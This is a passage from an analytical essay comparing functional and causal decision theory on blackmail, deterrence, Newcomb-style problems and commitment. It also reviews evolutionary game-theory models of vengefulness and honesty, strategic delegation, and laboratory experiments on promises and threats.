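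Logicians are still developing formal systems for such reasoning, among them *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to define the "do" operation for logical facts. It notes that the traveller's arrival in town depends on what her procedure returns, so to evaluate "do not pay" she has to set aside her knowledge that she has arrived. This problem doesn't come up with ordinary causes, because the effects of an act lie in the future and the agent has not seen them yet.

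The post also proposes a way to build the graph. The agent starts with a guess about which logical facts depend on which, then checks whether its probabilities fit the guess and revises the guess if they don't. If the agent already knows too many of the facts for this check to work, it can go back to an earlier state of knowledge or ask whether short arguments for two facts share steps. The post concedes that a proper theory would not need the initial guess.

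Other researchers build the dependence into their models. Game theorists usually assume that when one player considers changing its policy, the other players' policies stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption and defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may be functionally related. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. The definition explicitly assumes an agreed method for working out what would happen if an agent behaved differently, but it doesn't show where that method should come from.

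*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment with learning agents in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The open box always holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability *k*. Taking only the closed box is worth 10*k* dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 - *k*), so taking only the closed box is better when *k* is above 55 per cent. The agents chose the best option without supposing that a false mathematical statement was true, because their model of the world treats the prediction as dependent on the policy. But the researchers gave them that model, along with full information about the rewards. An agent bargaining with a stranger would have to find out for itself whether the stranger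 could read its policy.

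## Whether functional decision theory makes changed preferences unnecessary

An agent that follows FDT can refuse a blackmailer or retaliate against an attacker without coming to value revenge. If this is rational, the agent does not need the change of preferences that MacIntosh recommends. Schwarz, however, thinks it is absurd to refuse a small demand once a blackmailer has made it. He also thinks an engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could keep CDT and give the agent some pride.

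### Accepting ruin to save a dollar

Schwarz imagines someone who faces ruin unless she pays a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. She is certain that she will never be in such a position again, so refusing cannot discourage later blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Defenders of FDT point out that people who would refuse rarely receive such demands, but he thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received one.

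In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed but replied that the agent would still refuse a sufficiently reliable blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses when the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. At an error rate of one in two million, a policy of refusing costs 50 cents on average and paying costs $1. An FDT agent that receives the demand therefore refuses and is ruined, because the policy of refusing saves it 50 cents on average.

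Schwarz admits that this is a weak objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. He proposes changing what the agent wants instead. In his example, Stormy is thinking of blackmailing Donald, and exposure would hurt them both. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring them both down than submit, then under CDT he should refuse to pay. Stormy knows this, so she leaves him alone.

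Schwarz treats the prisoner's dilemma with a twin the same way. In his version, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will add the two. Confessing always leads to a total of ten years, while staying silent leads to two or ten, so she has no reason to confess.

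Pride strong enough to stop blackmail can also ruin the agent, however. To refuse a demand for $1, the proud agent must dislike submitting enough to give up more than $999,999 to avoid it. If the blackmailer threatens it by mistake, it will accept ruin rather than pay the dollar, just as the FDT agent would, so an engineer cannot avoid that outcome by choosing pride over FDT. But the proud agent does what it most wants, whereas the FDT agent ends up with something it ranks far below paying. Schwarz objects to calling the FDT agent's choice rational.

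### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a more extreme case, called Bomb. The blogger Elias Schmied rewrote it to make the details clearer in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. In his version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only because it expected her to take the right box if she saw a bomb in the left one. It gets one in a trillion trillion such predictions wrong.

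Under FDT she should take the left box. If her policy is to take it even when she sees a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have left it empty, and she can avoid the cleaning. If her policy is to take the right box, she will almost certainly have to clean. The first policy is better unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. Defenders of FDT judge the policy by all the cases in which the predictor might have applied it, and in nearly all of them she takes an empty box. Critics reply that she can see the bomb, so she knows that taking the left box will burn her to death.

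Some defenders add that a person in this position might be a simulation that the predictor is running to find out what the real person would do. A commenter on Schwarz's blog passed on a version of this argument, and Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The argument also works only if the predictor runs a simulation with experiences like hers. Even then, it may not favour FDT over CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the participant cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, because the simulation's choice affects what goes into the box.

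### How to measure success

As with Parfit's hitchhiker, the verdict depends on which people one compares. Among people who have received the demand for $1, those who pay are $999,999 better off than those who refuse. But among all the people the blackmailer considers, those who would refuse do better by 50 cents on average.

Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime. He also grants that, in the actual world, FDT might serve selfish agents well over their lifetimes. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he cannot prove that the test is the right one.

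A rule stated in Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* supports judging each act separately. It forbids choosing an act that you know will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative, and refusing to pay the $1 breaks it. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which the post discusses, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this rule for single acts should also accept one for sequences of choices. CDT appears to conflict with some attractive rules for sequences, so judging each act separately may not favour CDT as clearly as it first seems to.

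Other measures can favour other theories. Sjölander proposes a population-wide measure by which a new theory, personal decision theory, is best under certain assumptions.

Part of this dispute is about words. The blogger omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, argues that an agent can benefit from being the kind that acts irrationally. A reader asked what the two sides would still disagree about if nobody used the word "rational". Another replied that CDT identifies the most useful act in a given situation, while theories like FDT identify something close to the most useful decision procedure. Someone who accepts both descriptions can still ask whether an agent should choose the act or follow the procedure when they conflict, and comparing payoffs will not settle that.

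### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can do best in every situation, because anyone can invent a situation that rewards a bad theory. In their example, an agent that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically would do very well if a predictor paid only agents who followed that rule. They therefore limit their claim for FDT to fair problems, which they informally define as problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem.

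Yudkowsky and Soares point out a difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people choose, yet the FDT agent is always punished and a CDT agent might not be. They think the CDT agent should instead be punished for matching a copy of itself, but they have no general method for making such corrections.

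Schwarz objects to the phrase "depends only on". A supporter of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent cannot control. Calling the problem fair requires treating the prediction as dependent on the choice, and supporters of CDT deny that this dependence is relevant. A definition of fairness that both sides could accept without first agreeing on this point would help settle the matter, but nobody has produced one.

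Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do much worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather live miserably than never have existed. Following FDT, he reasons that if the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none. He therefore has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place would note that he already exists and stay childless and content.

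Heighn, a defender of FDT, calls the case unfair because it specifies that the father followed FDT. omnizoid answers that the son could have followed CDT and been happier. But a son who follows CDT does well only because his father reasoned differently. If both had followed CDT, the father would have stayed childless and the son would probably not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make the same kind of correction in the case of the copy.

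Even so, Procreation shows that FDT can be a poor choice for someone designing a single agent. An engineer who could decide how the son reasons, but not how the father did, would do better to build a CDT son. The FDT son gives up his happiness because his choice is linked to his father's. That link exists only because both men use the same theory, not because the father predicted the son's choice.

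omnizoid has another example that does not involve a father. A being creates only people who it predicts will cut off their own legs, and everyone would rather live without legs than not exist. This fits the informal definition of a fair problem, because the being cares only about what people will do. Those who would keep their legs almost never come into existence, while FDT agents do exist and then cut off their legs. omnizoid finds this absurd, since someone who already exists cannot lose her existence by keeping her legs. As in Bomb, the disagreement is about whether to judge the act or the policy, and no definition of fairness will resolve it.

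### The two designs compared

An engineer who wants a defender to deter attacks could build an FDT agent with ordinary preferences or a CDT agent that dislikes yielding to an attack as much as losing 25. In the deterrence game, both retaliate if attacked by a challenger that predicts well. If such a challenger attacks by mistake one time in a hundred, each defender gets 98.8 on average, measured by the original payoffs. Someone who watched only these games could not tell the two defenders apart.

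| Situation | FDT defender | Proud CDT defender |
|---|---|---|
| A good predictor attacks by mistake | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| The attacker took no account of how the defender would respond | Yields | Retaliates |
| Retaliating would cost 10,000, but the threat fails only once in 200 times | Retaliates | Yields |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Cooperates | Defects |

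The second row shows how pride can affect behaviour where it does no good. Against a challenger that attacks 30 per cent of the time whatever the defender would do, retaliating lowers the proud defender's average payoff from 70 to 64. Pride would also make it refuse a blackmailer who sent the same letter to everyone. An engineer could reduce these losses by making the agent proud only when dealing with good predictors, but then the agent would have to do much of the reasoning that FDT requires.

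The FDT defender has a corresponding weakness, because its response depends on what it believes about the challenger. If it wrongly concludes that the challenger cannot predict it, it will yield, and a challenger that foresees this will attack. The proud defender does not have to assess the challenger. Which design does better in practice depends on how often agents meet good predictors and how well they recognise them, both of which experiments could measure.

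In the third row, the harm from retaliating has grown since the engineer set the defender's pride, an aversion to yielding, at 25. That is now far too weak, so the challenger attacks and the defender yields. An aversion of more than 10,000 would work, but the defender would then retaliate even if its threats usually failed. The FDT defender recalculates and retaliates only if the threat fails less than about one per cent of the time.

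#### How much pride leaves out

An agent that is too proud to yield to threats still has no reason to give up the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes, but thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that they could arise with present technology. With the usual sums of money, people who take one box do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, and a predictor could be that accurate by using statistical patterns in how people choose. But the paper also argues that taking both boxes is rational in these realistic cases, which would mean that doing so is not a defect in Schwarz's agent.

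A commenter on Schwarz's blog suggested a case that is harder to dismiss, in which an aircraft has three identical autopilots. In Schwarz's version, three human pilots with the same information decide by majority vote whether to continue or divert. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that one of them was impaired and that the plane should divert. Under CDT, each pilot therefore seems to have reason to vote to divert, although all three are almost certainly healthy and the plane should continue. Schwarz called this perplexing and said it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

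Neither pride nor concern for others would help the pilots, because they already want the same thing. Concern for others may also not be enough in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, where ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. A CDT agent that expects the others to stay home will stay home too, however much it cares about them, because its vote wouldn't help them. FDT agents that know they reason alike will all vote.

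An engineer could make an agent value voting at more than $1,000, or dislike taking the second box in Newcomb's problem, but each added preference deals with only one kind of case. One of Schwarz's commenters complained that repairing a decision theory this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. Schwarz replied that CDT has fully precise formulations, while FDT is still only a sketch.

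#### Cases that nobody foresaw

FDT applies the same rule to new situations, whereas the proud defender's preferences must already cover them. Miller and colleagues doubted that a system could define blackmail precisely enough to come to dislike giving in to it. An FDT agent needs to know only whether the other side's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, so it does not need that definition.

It can also be hard to decide whether one thing depends on another in the sense FDT requires. omnizoid quotes an argument by MacAskill about a physical condition that makes people likely to take one box. If the condition also caused money to be in the closed box, the link would be a mere correlation, and an FDT agent would take both boxes. If instead another agent examined people for the condition and put money in the box of anyone who had it, MacAskill thinks a supporter of FDT would presumably call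 this a prediction and take one box, although the change seems too small to matter. Heighn denies that the second case involves the kind of dependence FDT requires, while omnizoid insists that it does. Until someone can say exactly when this dependence holds, FDT will not give clear advice in such cases, whereas a proud agent would at least know whether it wanted to yield.

#### Acting on one's own values

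Both agents can endorse retaliating when a threat fails. The proud defender retaliates because it would hate to yield. The FDT defender still prefers 0 to -20, but it approves of retaliating because the policy serves the values it has always had. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because it would expect an agent that switched to receive more letters. The proud agent also does not want to lose its pride.

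Whether both agents endorse retaliation depends on how endorsement is defined. Only the proud defender ranks the outcome of retaliating above the alternatives, but both agents approve of the reasoning that led to it. Under either definition, a failed threat is equally bad by the designer's values, whichever agent carries it out.

### What a CDT agent gains by rewriting itself

A CDT agent would not fully turn itself into an FDT agent to avoid these difficulties, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent will face an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

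1. Before anyone copies it, the agent can rewrite itself. If it makes itself cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, because the copy will contain the same change. The agent will get 2 instead of 1, so under CDT it should make the change.
2. Suppose it fails to do this and someone copies it.
3. Each copy can now rewrite itself before they play. A change to one has no effect on the other, so under CDT neither has a reason to make itself cooperate.

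An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite itself will prepare for predictions that others make from its new program, but not for predictions based on its old one, because rewriting itself can affect only the first kind. Its preferences are the same in both cases.

Writers call the successor that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would build "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined it after its creation, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what kind of successor it would build. On the AI Alignment Forum, the commenter dxu concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

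This leaves the agent open to what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

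Under CDT, the system should not take that chance. The researcher's forecast comes from the old code, which nothing the system does now can change. If the system expects the researcher to release the virus anyway, becoming an agent that refuses would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the change. An FDT system would make the change, reasoning that its decision is connected to the old code because the researcher can use that code to work out whether the system will rewrite itself.

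Changing preferences as MacIntosh recommends has the same limit if the agent considers only the change's causal effects. If a challenger has already made its forecast from an old copy of the defender, the defender cannot deter it by acquiring a wish for revenge. The limit does not apply to a defender that was proud from the start, because the old copy would be proud too. So an engineer who chooses Schwarz's design has to give the agent its pride before anyone can obtain a copy.

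### Loyalty to one's past self

Schmied proposes a position between the two designs. He suggests that people who defend FDT have really been studying what he calls commitment theory. Everyone agrees that it can be useful to bind oneself before meeting a predictor, so he recommends a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver when hitchhiking and refuses the blackmailer.

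Schmied says this leads to the same choices as FDT without requiring anyone to call those choices rational. Decision theory can still reserve "rational" for the act with the best effects, while commitment theory studies "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". People would keep the commitment because they feel loyal to their past selves. He compares this to deciding at night to get up early and then doing so despite not wanting to in the morning. He leaves open whether anyone could be loyal enough to take the box with the bomb.

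If someone makes the commitment for CDT's reasons, it covers only predictions made afterwards. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to exploit the gap. The retro blackmail case suggests it could matter for an AI system if someone kept its old code.

In the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He would prefer an account on which one should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to his essays on the subject, he calls commitment theory a starting point and argues that the full case for theories like FDT depends on claims about metaphysics.

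The loyalty Schmied describes looks very much like a new preference. His imagined person facing the bomb says she would hate herself if she betrayed her past self. If she hates that prospect enough, a supporter of CDT can explain her choice the same way as the proud defender's. She does what she most wants, given an aversion she did not have before the commitment.

Suppose the hitchhiker would dislike breaking her commitment as much as losing $5,000. She would pay a driver who asked for $1,000, but not one who asked for $10,000. Yet if the driver predicts her choice correctly 99 per cent of the time, a policy of paying $10,000 costs her $19,900 on average, while a policy of refusing costs her $990,000. An FDT agent would pay, and so would do much better. To match FDT in every case, her loyalty would have to outweigh everything else she cares about, including her own survival, whenever the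 two conflicted.

Loyalty that strong could count as either an overriding preference or a decision rule. Both descriptions would fit the same behaviour, so the choice between them is a matter of definition. But this preference would differ from the one MacIntosh has in mind. Once his defender has come to want revenge, its old preferences no longer affect what it does. A loyal agent has to keep consulting its old preferences to work out what its past self would have committed to. It must also work out how others would have responded to each possible commitment, which is the same calculation an FDT agent must make.

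## When having different preferences pays

MacIntosh and Schwarz both argue that an agent can do better by its original preferences if it comes to want something else. Economists have asked whether this is true of people. People who take revenge lose money and sometimes their lives, so natural selection should have removed the taste for revenge unless it also brings some benefit. For example, others may treat vengeful people more carefully. The results of models of this idea depend on whether others can tell who is vengeful.

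### Emotions as guarantees

Jack Hirshleifer proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that anger can make threats credible and gratitude can make promises credible. This works only if the emotion is hard to control. If a defender could calm down once it realized how much retaliation would hurt it, its anger wouldn't deter anyone. Similarly, Skyrms notes in *Commitment* (2008) that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* explodes if anyone tampers with it, which prevents its builders from backing out.

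Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied the idea to honesty. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush has a great advantage when others are looking for someone to trust. Frank's model explains tastes by how well they solve commitment problems.

In *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's paper, Uno (2021) works through the model with numbers. Two people can start a joint venture in which neither can monitor the other. If both are honest, each gets 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the honest partner gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 2. Anyone can instead choose a safer project that requires no trust and pays 2.

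If everyone could see who was honest, honest people would work together and get a payoff of 3, while cheats would get 2 and gradually disappear. If nobody could tell, a cheat would always do at least as well as an honest person with the same partner, so honesty would die out.

In the intermediate case, people give off imperfect signs of honesty, such as tone of voice or facial expression. Uno gives each person a score for these signs. Cheats score between 0 and 4 and honest people between 1 and 5, so only a score above 4 proves that someone is honest. Everyone wants a partner with a high score, so people end up with partners whose scores are close to their own. An honest person joins the venture only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest.

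- When honest people are very rare, only a score above 4 is convincing. About 14 per cent of honest people score that high, and they find each other and get 3. The rest get 2, so honest people average 2.14, compared with 2 for cheats.
- When cheats are very rare, people trust anyone who scores above 1. About 86 per cent of cheats do, and they get 4 while the others get 2. Cheats therefore average 3.72, compared with 3 for honest people.

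Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture of the two.

Honesty also has to be cheap enough to detect. Suppose that, for a fee, an honest person can find out for certain who else is honest. With these payoffs, the fee must be below 1, because otherwise the safer project is at least as good. If the fee is 0.2, an honest person who pays it ends up with 2.8. Trusting a stranger without checking yields more on average only when over 90 per cent of people are honest. Beyond that point, people stop checking and cheats begin to prosper. The share of honest people therefore stays near 90 per cent, and a higher fee would lower it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that Frank, in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, also argued that people will scrutinise each other more when they would lose more by meeting a cheat.

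### How preferences evolve

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed the indirect evolutionary approach, a general method for studying such questions. Agents act on their preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how many descendants or imitators they have. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. In Güth and Yaari's model, players know each other's preferences, and a taste for punishing exploitation can survive because others avoid exploiting players who have it.

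Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel reached a much more general result in 2007. They considered agents whose preferences depart from their true payoffs, for example through spite or overconfidence. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure, an agent does better with some of it than with none, because opponents see it and act differently. So evolution doesn't lead to a population that cares only about its true payoffs. The three also showed that this can still hold when others observe preferences imperfectly.

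Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) modeled a large population whose members meet at random in pairs to play a game, and in which evolution can produce any preferences over the game's outcomes. If players see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must give them the highest average payoff the game allows. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, players who want to cooperate only with others like themselves can displace those who always defect. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the original payoffs, so both players in a prisoner's dilemma defect, just as they would if nobody's preferences had changed.

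Hidden preferences do not rule out deterrence in the same way, because the threat to retaliate is already part of a Nash equilibrium of the deterrence game.

### When nobody can tell who is vengeful

Suppose a share *m* of defenders are vengeful and will retaliate if attacked, while the rest will yield. Challengers know *m* but cannot tell which defenders are vengeful. A challenger therefore faces retaliation with probability *m* and expects to gain from attacking only when *m* is below one third, the same threshold as against a single defender who might be bluffing. The table gives the defenders' payoffs by the original measure, which excludes any satisfaction from revenge.

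| Share of vengeful defenders | What challengers do | Vengeful defender gets | Ordinary defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Attack | -20 | 0 |
| Above 1/3 | Stay away | 100 | 100 |
| Above 1/3, with mistakes | Attack by mistake 1% of the time | 98.8 | 99 |

Vengeful defenders protect every defender, including those who would yield, when *m* is above one third. Below that, they lose 20 and protect nobody. A defender in a large population never gains by becoming vengeful, because one more vengeful defender hardly changes *m*.

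If challengers never made mistakes, a population with more than one third vengeful defenders could stay unchanged. But even rare mistakes leave vengeful defenders slightly worse off than other defenders, so their share slowly falls. Once it drops below one third, challengers start attacking everyone and vengefulness dies out.

Being recognisable some of the time is enough to change this. Suppose challengers recognise a vengeful defender with probability *s*, never mistake an ordinary defender for a vengeful one, and attack everyone they do not recognise as vengeful. A vengeful defender gets 100*s* - 20(1 - *s*), which is more than the ordinary defender's 0 if *s* is above one sixth. If *s* is one half, vengeful defenders do better until they make up half the population. They are then one third of the defenders not recognised as vengeful, so challengers no longer gain by attacking that group.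 If vengefulness spread further, ordinary defenders would be equally safe and would avoid the cost of retaliating against mistaken attacks.

An FDT defender also has no reason to retaliate if its policy does not affect the chance of an attack. But suppose more than one third of defenders run the same decision procedure, and challengers know this and can work out what it does. Each of these defenders can then reason that if the procedure returned "retaliate", challengers would leave everyone alone. Retaliating is therefore the better policy, even though challengers can't tell which defenders follow it. Defenders independently considering whether to acquire a taste for revenge can't reason this way, because one defender's change would not change the others.

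### When others often guess correctly

Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, studied a game in which players misjudge each other and make mistakes. The first player can opt out, which gives both players 0, or trust the second player. If the second player cooperates, each gets 1. If the second player cheats, it gets 2 and the first player loses 1. A vengeful first player then gives up another 2 to reduce the second player's payoff by 4. In one example, the second player misjudges whether the first is vengeful 10 per cent of the time, and players do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time.

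When few first players are vengeful, there is an equilibrium in which only the vengeful ones try to trust anyone, and second players try to cooperate only with those who seem vengeful. Vengeful players get an average payoff of 0.418, and other first players get -0.036. When more than 75 per cent are vengeful, second players try to cooperate with everyone. Other first players then get more than vengeful ones, 0.855 against 0.760, because they do not lose payoff by punishing mistakes. The share of vengeful players tends to move towards 75 per cent from either side.

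Friedman and Singh then let the strength of vengefulness evolve too. Stronger vengefulness is easier for others to recognise, but players lose more when they act on it. They found two long-run equilibria. In one, vengeful and unvengeful players both survive and benefit from trust. In the other, nobody is vengeful and trust brings almost no benefits. Vengefulness cannot easily arise in such a population, because a few slightly vengeful players would lose by taking revenge without deterring anyone. They suggest that vengefulness might first spread in small groups whose members meet repeatedly.

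Imitation is a harder problem. A mild person who looked vengeful would get the same protection without the losses that come from taking revenge. Friedman and Singh compare such a person to the viceroy butterfly, which resembles the poisonous monarch but does not carry its poison. They had sketched a solution for small groups, but the problem remained open for large, unstructured populations. A sign of vengefulness could help if displaying it required a sacrifice. Quillien explains that a sacrifice can make a signal reliable if sending it is more worthwhile for those who are really committed. Software agents that can read each other's code may have other ways to expose imitators.

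### Hiring someone with different aims

Someone who doesn't want to change their own preferences may be able to hire an agent with different ones. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that the owner of a firm can make more profit by hiring a manager who is not trying to maximise profit.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 60 minus the total number of units they produce. Each owner can pay their manager a bonus for each unit sold and lower the manager's base salary to keep total pay the same. Each firm sees the other's contract before choosing how much to produce.

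| Managers paid a bonus per unit | Firm A's output | Firm B's output | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A's, with a bonus of 15 | 30 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| Both, with a bonus of 12 | 24 | 24 | 288 | 288 |

If only firm A pays a bonus, its manager will produce more than a profit-maximising manager would. Firm B sees this and cuts its own output, so A's profit rises by 50. But B's owner can do the same, and when both choose their best contracts, each earns less than if neither could use bonuses. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices instead, owners prefer less aggressive managers, which keeps prices higher.

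The advantage disappears if the contract is secret, because Firm B cannot respond to a contract it doesn't see. A's owner then does best with a manager who maximises profit given what B is expected to produce. B's owner can reason the same way, and both firms return to 400. In the deterrence game, the defender could hire a commander and offer a bonus for retaliating, but the contract would not make an attack less likely if the challenger could not see it. If an attack came anyway, the defender would lose 20 plus the bonus.

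An observable contract can still fail if the parties can cancel it after an attack, as they can with a bond. Suppose the commander cares only about pay and is due a bonus of 5 for retaliating. The defender can offer the commander 6 to yield instead, losing 6 rather than 25, so the threat is no longer credible.

A commander who hates yielding is harder to buy off. If yielding is as bad for the commander as losing 30, the defender would have to pay at least 30 to avoid losing 20, so it lets the commander retaliate. The defender must also be unable to dismiss the commander after an attack. Delegation therefore works best when the agent really has the preferences the owner needs and the owner can't take back control.

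### Promises and threats in experiments

*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) compared promises and threats made by students at the Stockholm School of Economics. A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor, then worth about $8, to create 100 kronor. If the seller invested, an anonymous buyer proposed how to divide the 100. The seller could accept the proposal or reject it, leaving both with nothing from the sale. Each student played only once. If everyone cared only about money, sellers would accept almost any offer, so buyers would offer almost nothing and nobody would invest.

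In one version of the experiment, nobody could send messages. In another, sellers could send a written message with their investment decision, and most realised they could use it to make a threat. In the third, buyers could write before the seller decided, so they could make a promise.

| | No messages | Sellers could write | Buyers could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
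| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller, in kronor | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| Average profit from investing, in kronor | -12.86 | -6.43 | 8.75 |

Ten of the 16 investments in the third version followed an explicit promise, and all ten buyers kept their word. Most had promised the seller 80, enough to cover the investment and half of the remaining 40. In the second version, nine of the 21 sellers who invested threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less, and only one of those sellers carried out the threat. Another had threatened to reject anything below 80 but accepted 30.

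These students behaved much as Gauthier's second theory recommends, keeping promises that had worked and usually abandoning threats that had failed. But only five threats were tested. Ellingsen and Johannesson also considered whether people had seen through false promises, so that the promises they acted on were mostly honest. They thought this unlikely because the messages that attracted investment looked much like those that did not.

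Their explanation combines a dislike of breaking one's word with a dislike of unequal outcomes. The first works like a bond, with guilt as the penalty. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* makes a similar assumption in a model of people working together and finds that guilt can make a promise partly self-enforcing. The dislike of unequal outcomes makes fair promises easier to keep, because a buyer who dislikes having more than the seller gains less from cheating.

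A dislike of inequality can have the opposite effect on threats. A seller who accepts 50 loses 10 overall while the buyer gains 50, a difference of 60. If the seller carries out the threat and rejects the offer, the seller loses 60 and the buyer gets 0, so the seller is 50 worse off and the difference is still 60. Ellingsen and Johannesson estimated that breaking one's word felt as bad as losing about 24 kronor, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 44. That would be too little to make someone give up 50.

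Showing emotion may make some threats more convincing. In the experiment in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, people decided how much money to offer someone who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They read the other person's written demand while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. An angry face led to higher offers when the demand was for 70 per cent of the money, but made no difference when it was for an equal split, which was already believable. This supports the theory that some expressions make messages more credible. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces that theory to the game theory of credible threats. The experiment measured whether people believed the threat and did not test whether angry people carry out more threats.

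#### A later experiment on threats

People carried out threats more often in a later experiment with a different game. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested 294 people, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, the first player could share, keeping $7 and leaving the second player $13, or grab. After a grab, the second player could accept $3 and let the first keep $17, or punish the first by leaving both with nothing. Other versions used different amounts, and some required the first player to grab twice. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message first.

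First players shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they were not. In the versions with a single chance to grab, they shared after 66 per cent of threats and 46 per cent of other messages. Second players punished 43 per cent of grabs when they had made a threat and 18 per cent when they had sent some other message.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this through anger that depends on expectations. A second player who expects $13 and then can get no more than $3 is frustrated by the missing $10. In their model, the angrier the player gets, the more it wants to reduce the other's payoff. A second player who had expected the first player to grab would not be frustrated and would accept the $3. Expecting a threat to work can therefore make it credible, because being ignored is then more frustrating and punishing is more attractive. This resembles the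 preference revision that MacIntosh recommends, except that the second player does not need to choose it and the anger can pass.

The experiment supports parts of this explanation. Second players who made threats expected more sharing and said they were more likely to punish. Those who sent mostly threats also reported slightly more anger at being ignored. However, people who said they were willing to punish unfair treatment sent more threats, so some of the difference in punishment may come from who chose to threaten. Threats still predicted more punishment after the researchers controlled for differences between individuals.

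The results of the two experiments may differ because punishment had different effects on inequality. In Stockholm, rejecting an equal split cost the seller 50 kronor and left the gap between the two players unchanged. In the later game, punishing could cost the second player $3 and remove a gap of $14. Ellingsen and Johannesson's explanation would also imply more punishment in the later game.

Allowing messages raised second players' earnings and lowered first players'. But first players may have been too cautious. In the versions with messages and a single chance to grab, they put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average, while second players put their own chance of punishing at 45 per cent. A first player who cared only about money should have shared only if the chance was above a threshold of 53 to 67 per cent, depending on the amounts. Threats therefore seem to have worked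 partly because first players expected more punishment than second players planned.

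## How AI agents could show what they are committed to

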